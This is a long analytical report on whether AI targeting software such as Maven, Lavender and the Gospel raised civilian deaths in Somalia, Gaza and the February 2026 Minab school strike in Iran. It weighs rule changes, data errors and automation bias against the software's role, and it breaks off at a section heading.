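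The new, looser rules took effect about eight months before Maven arrived, so they covered every strike in the "after" period but only some in the "before" period. If, hypothetically, 20 of the 64 earlier strikes took place in the 16 months under the old rules and 44 in the eight months under the new ones, the monthly rate would have risen from 1.3 strikes to 5.5 when the rules changed, and then only to 6.4 after Maven arrived. Airwars dates each incident, so it could calculate the actual split.

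The wider surge in US strikes also appears to have begun before Maven was deployed. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year in office, more than three times as many as in the year before. That year ended in January 2018, a few weeks after Maven's first deployment.

Evidence from later years also suggests that the rules mattered more than the software. Maven spread through the US military and came to support Africa Command, yet the 2019 record of 63 strikes in a year stood until 2025. That year, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the requirement for White House approval of strikes outside formal war zones, and the United States carried out 124 strikes in Somalia. An Africa Command spokeswoman confirmed that his directive was connected with the increase, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Quietly Oversees Record-Breaking 58 Bombing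 Strikes In Somalia* (2026). Maven may still have helped commanders to use this freedom. Shabibi points out that its aims included finding more targets and speeding up attacks.

Shabibi writes that it is "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it, and he does not claim to have shown that Maven caused the deaths. His stronger claim is that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. These figures contain no such evidence, but a benefit would be hard to detect in them even if it existed. If the looser rules alone would have raised deaths per strike to 0.7, for example, a rise to only 0.52 would mean that something had saved lives. Palantir, which makes the Maven Smart System, told him that its technology was critical to protecting civilians, but offered no figures in the reply that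 Bot Mutiny quotes.

### Isolating the software's effect

The Pentagon could run a much better test with its own records. Maven reached more than 60 sites during 2018, presumably not all at once, so an auditor could compare how civilian deaths per strike changed in units that had Maven and in units under the same rules that were still waiting for it. The auditor would also need to know whether anyone acted on a Maven detection in each strike, because the program could not have affected strikes where it wasn't used.

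The units being compared would have to be fighting similar wars, and those in Somalia and Yemen may not have been. Strikes surged in both countries in 2017, and Shabibi does not name Yemen among the countries where Maven arrived that December. Roughly 100 of the 161 strikes that Purkiss counted must have hit Yemen, since Airwars lists only 64 for Somalia over two full years. In 2018 US Central Command reported just 36 strikes in Yemen, in a statement that Airwars has archived. Using Yemen as the control would therefore attribute a large increase in Somalia to Maven, when the difference may have come from the two campaigns' targets and priorities.

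Whether the software makes identification more accurate and whether it adds strikes need separate tests. To test accuracy, researchers could give analysts archived footage of strikes where investigators have since identified the victims, and show Maven's labels to only half of the analysts. To test whether the software adds strikes, an auditor could count the attacks that began with something only the software had noticed. Even if the software makes identification more accurate, it could still raise total deaths by adding many more strikes.

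### Barisha and al-Qaim

In October 2019, a detection by the software reportedly led to an attack near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, and most of their surveillance was focused on it. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

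A man named Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends were in the vehicle, going home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

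If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was the human judgement, made during a dangerous raid, that the people inside were a threat. But the software contributed, since the men might have driven past unnoticed without it. Better object detection could have helped them only if it had also given the commander a reason to doubt that they were fighters.

A correct detection can also protect the attackers. In another raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. A member of the Maven team argued in a LinkedIn post that Maven software would have saved the ten civilians killed in a 2021 strike in Kabul, which Kraus says was carried out without Maven's help. The team member blamed Google, whose employees had protested against the project, for delaying the software. His claim about Kabul is harder to assess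 than the one about Barisha, because it depends on what staff would have done with a warning they never received.

The evidence on al-Qaim, a town in western Iraq that US aircraft bombed in February 2024, is much thinner. Iraq's government said that civilians were among the dead. According to *Project Maven*, a wiki article, the Pentagon credits Maven with targeting support for air strikes in Iraq, Syria and Yemen that year. By then Maven combined many kinds of intelligence, so its support could have ranged from proposing a building as a target to displaying a list that people had drawn up. The Pentagon's general acknowledgement does not show which kind of support Maven gave at al-Qaim, or whether the attack would have gone ahead without it.

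## How did machine-generated targets affect civilian deaths in Gaza?

Israel has been more open than the Pentagon about using machines to produce targets. Its war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, has killed far more people than the campaign in Somalia. Journalists have described three Israeli programs, the Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, mostly from interviews with anonymous intelligence officers. The best-supported explanation for the scale of the deaths is that commanders loosened their rules for approving strikes on the first day of the war. The software probably added to the toll by supplying more people and buildings to attack under those rules, but nobody has published the data needed to say by how much.

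### What the three programs did

The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other sites to bomb. *'A mass assassination factory'*, an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news outlet +972 Magazine, reports that these include private houses where suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad live. A December 2024 Washington Post investigation describes the Gospel as a system built on hundreds of predictive algorithms, which search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. One of the military's algorithms looked through thousands of satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried a rocket. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. An analyst then vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the "target bank", a store of targets ready for attack.

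+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reports that Lavender's developers gave it data on known operatives, from which it learned the features they shared. It then looked for those features among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, or often changing phones or addresses, could raise a person's rating. According to the Post, being named in Hamas files could too. Some of these features also fit fighters' relatives and families displaced by the war.

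No published account gives the Lavender rating at which a person became a target, and the cut-off varied. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, it began to list police and civil defence workers. Someone who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider fighters. A program trained on a rescue worker's phone calls will tend to rate other rescue workers highly.

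Where's Daddy was one of several programs that tracked listed people and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. It did not check whether the person was a fighter or who else was in the house. One source told +972 that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Accounts differ on how the programs worked together. The Post reports that estimates from the various algorithms fed into the Gospel. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), published in the New York Times, describes Lavender as a database of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses. Kingsley reports a common procedure in which software detected when a phone seemed to be near its owner's home and recorded the calls. Arabic-speaking soldiers then listened to work out whether they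 had found a wanted man. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

### The account of April 2024

Six intelligence officers who had served in the war told +972 that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the early weeks. About two weeks in, staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its targets by hand and judged that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind them. One of the six, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked only that the person was a man, usually by listening to his voice, because the militant groups' armed wings have no women. This check could not detect when Lavender had listed the wrong man. B. said most such mistakes happened when a fighter had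 given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone else.

It is unclear what the 10% error rate measured. +972 treats it as the share of listed people who did not belong to Hamas's armed wing, but also says the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", which ran Gaza's government and employed many people who never fought. If the sample had 300 people, chance could have shifted the result by only three or four percentage points, while the definition of affiliation could have shifted it much more. The figure also applies only to the cut-off in use when staff drew the sample. Officers later lowered the cut-off, which would have added people whose links to Hamas were less certain and probably raised the error rate.

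Two of the officers said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior fighter whom Lavender marked, whereas it had previously allowed none. B. recalled that the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five and later rose again. The army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in order to kill a battalion or brigade commander. One source said it authorised about 300 for the strike on Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, on 17 October 2023.

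The officers' dates are hard to reconcile. One officer, E., said the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save bombs. If he is right, it was ending at about the time the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. Another source said the tracking programs began to include everyone on those lists only some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. Whichever account is correct, thousands of people died before the approval. By the fourteenth day, the dead included 1,903 children, about 1,000 women and 187 elderly men.

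### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected these claims in a statement to The Guardian, which published a parallel report. The IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It said analysts use such tools for help but must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition and the IDF's additional restrictions.

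The statement also defended the strikes themselves. According to the statement, international law treats members of an organised armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities as lawful targets, and the IDF's policy on this did not change during the war. The statement added that IDF procedures require a separate assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target, and that the IDF does not carry out a strike if the expected harm is excessive. Commanders were said to judge whether harm is excessive by what they know before the strike, not by its results.

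The IDF said it considers the building, nearby civilians and infrastructure when choosing munitions. It said the clear majority of its munitions were guided. It called unguided bombs standard equipment in developed militaries and said that aircraft systems calculate where trained pilots should release them. It accused Hamas of systematically using civilians as shields by operating from homes, hospitals, mosques and schools. It said that it directs strikes only at military targets, tries to reduce civilian harm as far as feasible and investigates exceptional incidents. It "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

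An Israeli officer's earlier public remarks make it hard to accept that the military had no program that estimated whether someone was a militant. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence corps, described software that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that staff ranked the results and set a threshold, although people made the final decisions. Three people also described Lavender's scores to the Post.

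The dispute over human review is harder to settle because the IDF described what its directives require, while the officers described what they did, so both accounts could be true. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, says outsiders cannot fully test the reported claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems. It still argues that the evidence shows the tools serving speed more than accuracy.

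### Seconds or hours of review

The Post interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. They said that vetting a target from the Gospel or Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, staff needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, but the military reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some poorly trained soldiers attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times staff had to confirm only that the target was male. He thought it acceptable to halve the work in wartime, but objected that "sometimes they cut all the work".

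Kahn and colleagues cite the Post article in a footnote of their 2026 paper on the West Point cadets. They conclude that the reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the levels of confidence commanders were willing to accept. The Post's evidence supports the point about commanders, who decided that one source was enough. But the Post also heard about checks only of the target's sex and strikes with no corroboration, so its evidence doesn't justify dismissing the reports of hurried review. The two explanations also overlap, because reviewers have less to check and finish sooner when a commander accepts less certainty.

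Kingsley, whose team interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that practice varied between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's armed wing. Three officers said that in other units, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. So B.'s figure of 20 seconds may be accurate for his own work but not for the whole army. No public record shows how many strikes received each kind of review.

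Superiors may also have had trouble knowing what to overrule. A former senior official told the Post that intelligence reports did not show commanders whether a finding came from a person or an algorithm. An internal audit found that some of the Arabic-language software made errors with slang. For example, Hamas operatives often said "batikh", or watermelon, when they meant a bomb, and the software could not distinguish these conversations from ones about fruit. An analyst who opened the underlying evidence could notice the mistake, but a commander who read only the report had no particular reason to question the finding.

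### The order of 7 October

According to Kingsley, the military leadership gave mid-ranking officers authority at 1 p.m. on the first day of the war to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. The order covered strikes on even the lowest-ranking fighters and on minor sites such as small ammunition stores. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers could often strike only if they concluded that no civilian would be hurt. They could sometimes risk five deaths, but rarely ten or more. The Post cites testimonies collected by Breaking the Silence, an Israeli human rights organisation, that put the new limit at about 15 civilian deaths for a strike on a low-level Hamas member.

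A second order, on the evening of 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials called this limit a precaution. Michael Schmitt, a professor at West Point, told the Times that mid-ranking officers might read it as a quota to fill. The military removed the limit two days later, leaving no cap on the total.

From November the military tightened some rules, halving the number of civilians that officers could endanger when they attacked low-ranking fighters who posed no immediate threat. The limits still stayed well above those of earlier wars. The IDF acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October but said its methods remained lawful, citing the scale of Hamas's attack, the group's tunnels and its practice of hiding among civilians. A standing limit does not by itself contradict the IDF's claim that it assesses each strike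 separately. But A., an officer in a target operations room, told +972 that in practice "the principle of proportionality did not exist."

Israel tried to kill Shaldan al-Najjar, a senior commander in Islamic Jihad, under both sets of rules. Before Israel struck his home in August 2014, officers telephoned two neighbours and dropped a small projectile on the roof as a warning. The warning let everyone escape, including al-Najjar. On 10 October 2023 an aircraft hit his siblings' home without warning while he was visiting. A guided one-ton bomb killed him and 20 members of his extended family, including a two-month-old boy. Israel had known who he was for at least nine years, so it did not need Lavender to identify him as a target. The differences in rules, warnings and weapons are enough to explain the difference in deaths between the two strikes.

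### How many of the dead were civilians?

The Gaza Health Ministry's death count, which does not separate fighters from civilians, reached about 15,000 by the ceasefire of late November 2023, 45,000 by December 2024 and about 62,000 by summer 2025. The IDF says that Hamas controls the ministry and that its data are full of inconsistencies, but +972 reports that the military itself considers the totals reliable and has relied on them almost exclusively. Several independent studies suggest that the totals are too low, perhaps by tens of thousands, partly because many bodies lie under rubble.

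Deaths within families suggest that many people died at home. In the first month, 1,340 families lost 6,120 people, more than half of all those killed, according to UN figures that +972 quotes. By 11 November, at least 312 families had lost ten or more members, compared with 20 families in the whole 2014 war. These figures fit the officers' accounts of attacks on fighters in their houses, but they do not show which houses had a fighter inside.

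Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, for a total of at least 2,040 deaths. That was almost five times as many such strikes as it had documented in any comparable period anywhere since its founding a decade earlier. According to Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, the Times used its data to show the effect of the new rules. A strike that killed 15 bystanders was within the limit of 20, so a high death toll does not by itself show that software or staff made a mistake.

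The Israeli military's records provide the most direct evidence of how many of the dead were fighters. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* describes an intelligence database that in May 2025 named 47,653 people as active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. The Health Ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths, so if everyone else who died was a civilian, civilians made up 83% of the dead.

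Israeli officials have publicly given much higher figures for dead militants. The share of civilians depends heavily on which figure one subtracts from the 53,000:

| Militants counted as dead | Origin of the figure | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|
| 7,330 | Database, certain deaths only | 86% |
| 8,900 | Database, certain and probable deaths | 83% |
| 17,000 | Estimate by the army's Southern Command, late 2024, without names | 68% |
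| 20,000 | The chief of staff's retirement speech, January 2025 | 62% |
| 23,000 | Military sources cited by an Israeli research centre, June 2025 | 57% |

The 83% could be too high, because the database omits fighters whom the military killed but could not name, and people who fought without belonging to either group. The figure could also be too low, because counting missing civilians would raise the total. Some dead fighters lie in tunnels and may not be in the ministry's count. If so, subtracting them from that count understates the number of civilians.

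One known weakness of the larger Israeli figures is that, according to a security source, the military relied at the start of the war on commanders' own reports of how many terrorists they had killed. An intelligence source who accompanied troops said people were "promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death". One battalion in Rafah recorded about 100 people it had killed as terrorists, but an officer testified that all but two had been unarmed. The IDF first responded to +972 without disputing the database figures. Three weeks later it rephrased its answer and called them incorrect, but gave no others. Even the IDF's highest public figure for militants killed would mean that most of the dead were civilians.

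None of these shares isolates the effect of machine-generated targets on civilian deaths, because the 53,000 dead include people killed by ground troops and by strikes on targets that analysts had chosen before the war. The database also contains more names than the 37,000 people whom Lavender reportedly marked at its peak, so the length of Lavender's list does not prove that it was inflated with civilians. Checking that would require comparing the names on the list with those in the database.

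### Which causes depended on software?

The IDF has not released its strike files, which could show which program, if any, first proposed each target, how many deaths staff expected and who checked the intelligence. Still, the order of events and comparisons with earlier wars help to separate the possible causes of civilian deaths.

Commanders raised the casualty threshold within hours of the attack, about two weeks before the reported decision to adopt Lavender's lists, so the increase did not depend on the software. The threshold also affected attacks independently of the software. B., who had the same software before and after the limit fell from 15 to five for a time, said the lower limit made attacks "really difficult" because officers could not bomb a house if the whole family was at home. Some people who spoke to the Post thought that automation had encouraged the looser rules by making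 it easy to find low-level militants. Automation may have influenced later decisions to keep the limits high, but Kingsley's sources traced the original order to fear of an existential threat.

The link between software and the number of targets is stronger. The military struck far more targets per day than in its earlier wars in Gaza:

| Operation | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
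| Cast Lead, 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | 8 | About 1,500 | 188 |
| Protective Edge, 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| First 35 days from 7 October 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

The pace of strikes was already at its highest in the first five days, when the military struck 2,687 targets, or 537 a day, largely from a target bank that staff had compiled before the war. By the IDF's count, 1,329 of these were "power targets", a category that covers high-rises and public buildings such as banks and universities, which can be found without a prediction program. +972's sources said the military bombed them to put pressure on Hamas through the population, while the air force said every attack had a legitimate military target.

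Officers told Kingsley that the air force used up much of the target bank within days. In earlier wars, 100 to 200 strikes a day had exhausted the supply of valuable targets in between ten days and three weeks. This time the military still hit about 410 targets a day over the following 30 days. Two people familiar with the operation told the Post that AI had refilled the bank quickly enough to keep the campaign going without interruption. Software therefore helped greatly in sustaining that pace against individually selected targets, and may have been necessary. Without it, the military might have slowed down, or it might have bombed with less information about what it was hitting.

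How much the software added is uncertain because the figures come from Israel and serve its publicity. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff who promoted the technology, said the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new machine produced 100 a day in 2021. The yearly figure presumably describes peacetime work by far fewer people. The Post also reports that the IDF said on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets. At the average rate for the first 35 days, the military would have hit about 11,600 targets by then. The IDF thus seems to credit the Gospel with some part in nearly every strike, including those on targets identified before the war.

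The IDF told the Post that its tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy" of a human-led process. This could be true of individual strikes if, for example, a program corrected the location of a rocket launcher beside a block of flats. But the IDF gave no figures for deaths per strike with and without the tools, and even if each strike killed fewer civilians, the extra strikes could have raised the total.

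Israel had chosen to bomb fighters at home before its military developed Lavender in 2020. In the 2014 war, 606 of the Palestinian civilians killed, about a quarter of the total, belonged to families whose homes Israel bombed. But watching thousands of people at once and acting when any of them came home probably required automated alerts from Where's Daddy or a similar system. Officers could have used the same tracking to wait until a man was away from his family, but several sources said the army preferred homes because people were easier to locate there.

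Targeting software did not choose the heavy bombs. In the first two weeks, 90% of the munitions Israel dropped weighed 1,000 or 2,000 pounds. The air force sometimes used one-ton bombs on targets that a smaller weapon could have destroyed, though a senior officer said it needed heavy bombs to reach tunnels. Three of +972's sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets from Lavender, to save expensive ones. CNN reported a US intelligence estimate that about 45% of the air force's munitions were unguided, which is consistent with the IDF's claim that most were guided. The software may have contributed indirectly to the use of unguided bombs, because the air force was running short of guidance kits by November and a longer list of targets would have used them up sooner.

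Lavender could also cause deaths directly by listing the wrong person. To compare this with the effect of the rules, suppose the military bombs 100 houses, each containing one listed man and ten civilians, and Lavender is wrong about ten of the men. The strikes kill 1,010 civilians. A perfect program would have prevented ten strikes and saved 110 civilians, but the other 90 strikes would still have killed 900. A limit of five expected civilian deaths per strike would have forbidden all 100 strikes. If Lavender was wrong about 30 of the men, misidentification would account for 330 of 1,030 civilian deaths, or almost a third. Its true error rate matters a good deal, but most of the deaths in this example result from the decision to accept ten bystander deaths for each listed man. Some errors also came from outdated data. Six officers told Kingsley that the military's databases were partly out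 of date, which could mislead a human analyst as easily as a program.

The forecasts of civilian deaths are the clearest example of a bad automated method. Officers often lacked time to watch a building, so they relied on a model that divided Gaza into 620 sectors and used phone and Wi-Fi signals to estimate how many residents remained in each. They typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its neighbourhood. One soldier told the Post about a version that showed a green light if estimated occupancy was 25% or less, after which a commander could decide whether to bomb.

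Suppose that 1,000 people lived in a district before the war and phone signals suggest that 240 remain, so the light is green. For a building that once housed 40 people, the model predicts about ten, well within the limit of 20. But if half of the remaining residents have no working phone, 480 people are still in the district. If relatives have also moved into that building, it may hold 60. Power cuts made the first of these errors likely, and the model did not account for people crowding together for safety. Several hours also often passed between the estimate and the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force tried to kill a man who handled money for Islamic Jihad, seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

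This model used basic statistics rather than advanced AI. Staff could have telephoned residents to ask whether they were at home, though this would have been slower. From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model's estimates were catastrophically inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts asked colleagues to use drones more often to check for civilians, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. Eleven officers told Kingsley that the military rarely tried to count the civilians it had killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so staff had almost no way to find out how accurate the forecasts were.

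## Why was a school in Minab struck, and did AI contribute?

Outdated records misled Israeli officers in Gaza, and they seem to explain the deadliest known mistake of the American war in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of that war, US missiles destroyed a girls' primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. American planners apparently believed that the building still belonged to the naval base next door. No published evidence shows that this error came from software. But officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry say that some staff trusted the Maven Smart System to catch outdated information, and it did not catch this error.

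### The attack

American and Israeli air strikes on Iran began at 9:45 a.m. local time on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to Amnesty International (2026), the provincial governor said that the Shajareh Tayyebeh school was hit an hour later. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* reports that between 170 and 264 pupils were present, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which reports to Iran's supreme leader.

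Accounts differ on the number and timing of the missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds, while Just Security counts three missiles hitting the compound in rapid succession. A photograph caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* mentions two strikes about 40 minutes apart, which might have given somebody time to notice children fleeing and stop the second attack. A munitions specialist who examined images for Reuters thought the school and the base were struck at the same time or nearly so.

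Fox News quotes a journalist, Banafsheh Zand, who said the school served the children of Revolutionary Guard naval personnel and accused Iran of using the pupils as shields. Even if she is right about the parents, their jobs would not make the pupils or the building lawful targets. United Nations investigators found no information that anyone used the school for military purposes.

### Reconciling the death tolls

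Published death tolls range from 150 to 180. In the first days, Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva said that 150 students had died (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, Reuters). *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) gives the highest single count, at least 175 dead. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives more detailed counts.

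| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador, early March | 150 | 150 "students" |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| Independent investigators cited by Shalev | 157 | 123 |
| Just Security | At least 165 | Not given separately |
| UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
| Turse | At least 175 | Not given separately |
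| Iranian claims cited by Fox News | 168–180 | Mostly girls aged 7 to 12 |

The best-supported toll is 156 or 157, including 120 to 123 children, because these two counts nearly agree and both break the dead down by category. The prosecutor also listed 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver and a pharmacy technician, although the categories as Shalev gives them add up to 155. The ambassador's 150 was probably an early figure for everyone who died. Several of the higher totals date from March, when people were still identifying bodies. They may include duplicates or people killed elsewhere in the compound, but nobody has published work that reconciles the figures.

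The US government has not confirmed any toll. Zand told Fox News that every figure came from Iranian government sources and that the number of new graves did not match the claims. Her objection is a reason for caution about the exact number, but it casts little doubt on the scale, because US officials who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry have not disputed that the strike killed many children.

### What the United States has acknowledged

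Within days of the strike, two US officials told Reuters that American forces were probably responsible. By 11 March the US military had reached the same conclusion in a preliminary finding, according to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch (2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside US Central Command (Centcom), which had carried out the attack. In May Centcom's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But in July President Trump told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

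It is unclear how far the investigation has got. In July, Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a CNN report, said that the Pentagon had failed for months to begin the last phase. In September, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for several months. Both accounts could be true if the officials meant a report on the earlier phases. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers wanted to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said only that the investigation was continuing.

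The elections have passed, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released the report. 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news summary that draws partly on The Atlantic, noted on 22 November that officials had still not given the causes of the strike. A provision in the House defence bill would require the Pentagon to send Congress the final report within 30 days of completing it. The Pentagon could easily avoid that deadline by continuing to call the investigation unfinished.

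In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to KBC's *UN experts say grounds to believe US committed war crimes*, the mission concluded that the school was the "intended point of impact", partly because survivors said missiles had struck it twice. A State Department official dismissed the findings as not credible.

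That conclusion is compatible with earlier reports of outdated targeting data, because a planner who believes that a school is a naval building will aim at it deliberately. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* nevertheless contrasts the two. The mission based its legal case on recklessness and on the American failure to do everything feasible to verify the target, which it said "went beyond negligence". Human Rights Watch also rejects the idea of a "blameless mistake". Because the mission relied partly on press reports about the US inquiry, its findings add little independent evidence about why planners chose the building.

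### How the building stayed on the target list

The school occupied land that had once been inside the naval compound. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the two was built some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school also had its own entrances. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school had a website and was active on social media, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

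In 2019 an American intelligence analyst recorded changes at the site. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting from June, the analyst used a tool that was not linked to the official target database. In its headline, The Decoder describes the note as identifying a school, but accounts of the note's contents mention only changes to the site. If the analyst had written "new wall, possible change of use", a planner would still have needed to investigate. Staff reviewed the building several times after the analyst made the note, but did not update the database.

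The database at the centre of the system, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. In 2020, Congress's audit office warned about long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the main one. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both systems, did not directly address these faults when Bloomberg asked about them.

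The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall, the entrances and the play markings had appeared, so its age alone would not explain the mistake. Either reviewers did not recognise the school in the pictures, or they accepted the written classification without examining the pictures closely. Newer images would have helped only if somebody had compared them with the old ones or asked what the building was for.

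There were further chances to catch the error before the attack. Nobody has said publicly whether Centcom asked for target vetting, which is optional in US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Centcom did review its targets in some form. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials as saying that people would normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for a computerised comparison of old and new images. The officials did not know whether anyone had requested this comparison for Minab.

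The Pentagon's civilian harm specialists did not review the site either. Hegseth had cut several of their teams by roughly 90% in total, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Planners had also decided not to involve the specialists. Their reviews, which included mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, were never compulsory but had become routine. The officials who describe this gap are unsure whether a review would have exposed the error.

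Most of this account comes from anonymous officials, and much of it from one newsroom, Bloomberg News. The Straits Times credits the findings about imagery and AI to a Bloomberg investigation, and the Los Angeles Times cites Bloomberg for the 2019 note, so the fact that several outlets report the same chain of failures does not mean each has confirmed it independently.

### What Maven and Claude did

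The US military first used Maven to detect objects in drone video. By 2026, Centcom was using it to organise the whole campaign. Maven draws on more than 150 data sources and lets staff assemble a strike plan in one program. Before the Iran war, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets. People involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told the Los Angeles Times that Maven had cut much of that work to several minutes. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds.

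Maven also contained Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. Reports differ on what Claude did. Albergotti's sources said it scanned and summarised documents. Military Times reports that it ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but this may confuse Claude with Maven as a whole, and the targets suggested by software with those US forces hit. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that the software generated "hundreds" of coordinates.

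Much less is known about this particular target. Officials say that staff entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, already classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. The wrong classification therefore came before Maven's recommendation. Albergotti's sources say that the military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas a fixed naval compound would have come from a list that Centcom had maintained for decades. No public account shows that Claude ranked the site, summarised its file or wrote a legal justification for striking it. If Claude did write a justification, it would presumably have relied on the same wrong classification and could have made it more persuasive.

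The strongest evidence that AI contributed comes from the officials, who said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and assumed it would flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know where this assumption came from. If they are right, this was automation bias, specifically an error of omission. An officer who sees no warning beside a target may think the software has checked it when nothing has.

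Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality, but said users often come to expect more than the contract provides. After the strike, Palantir added a function that looks for reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore possible to build, but outsiders can't tell how well it works without figures for missed errors and false alarms.

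### Bad data or too little time?

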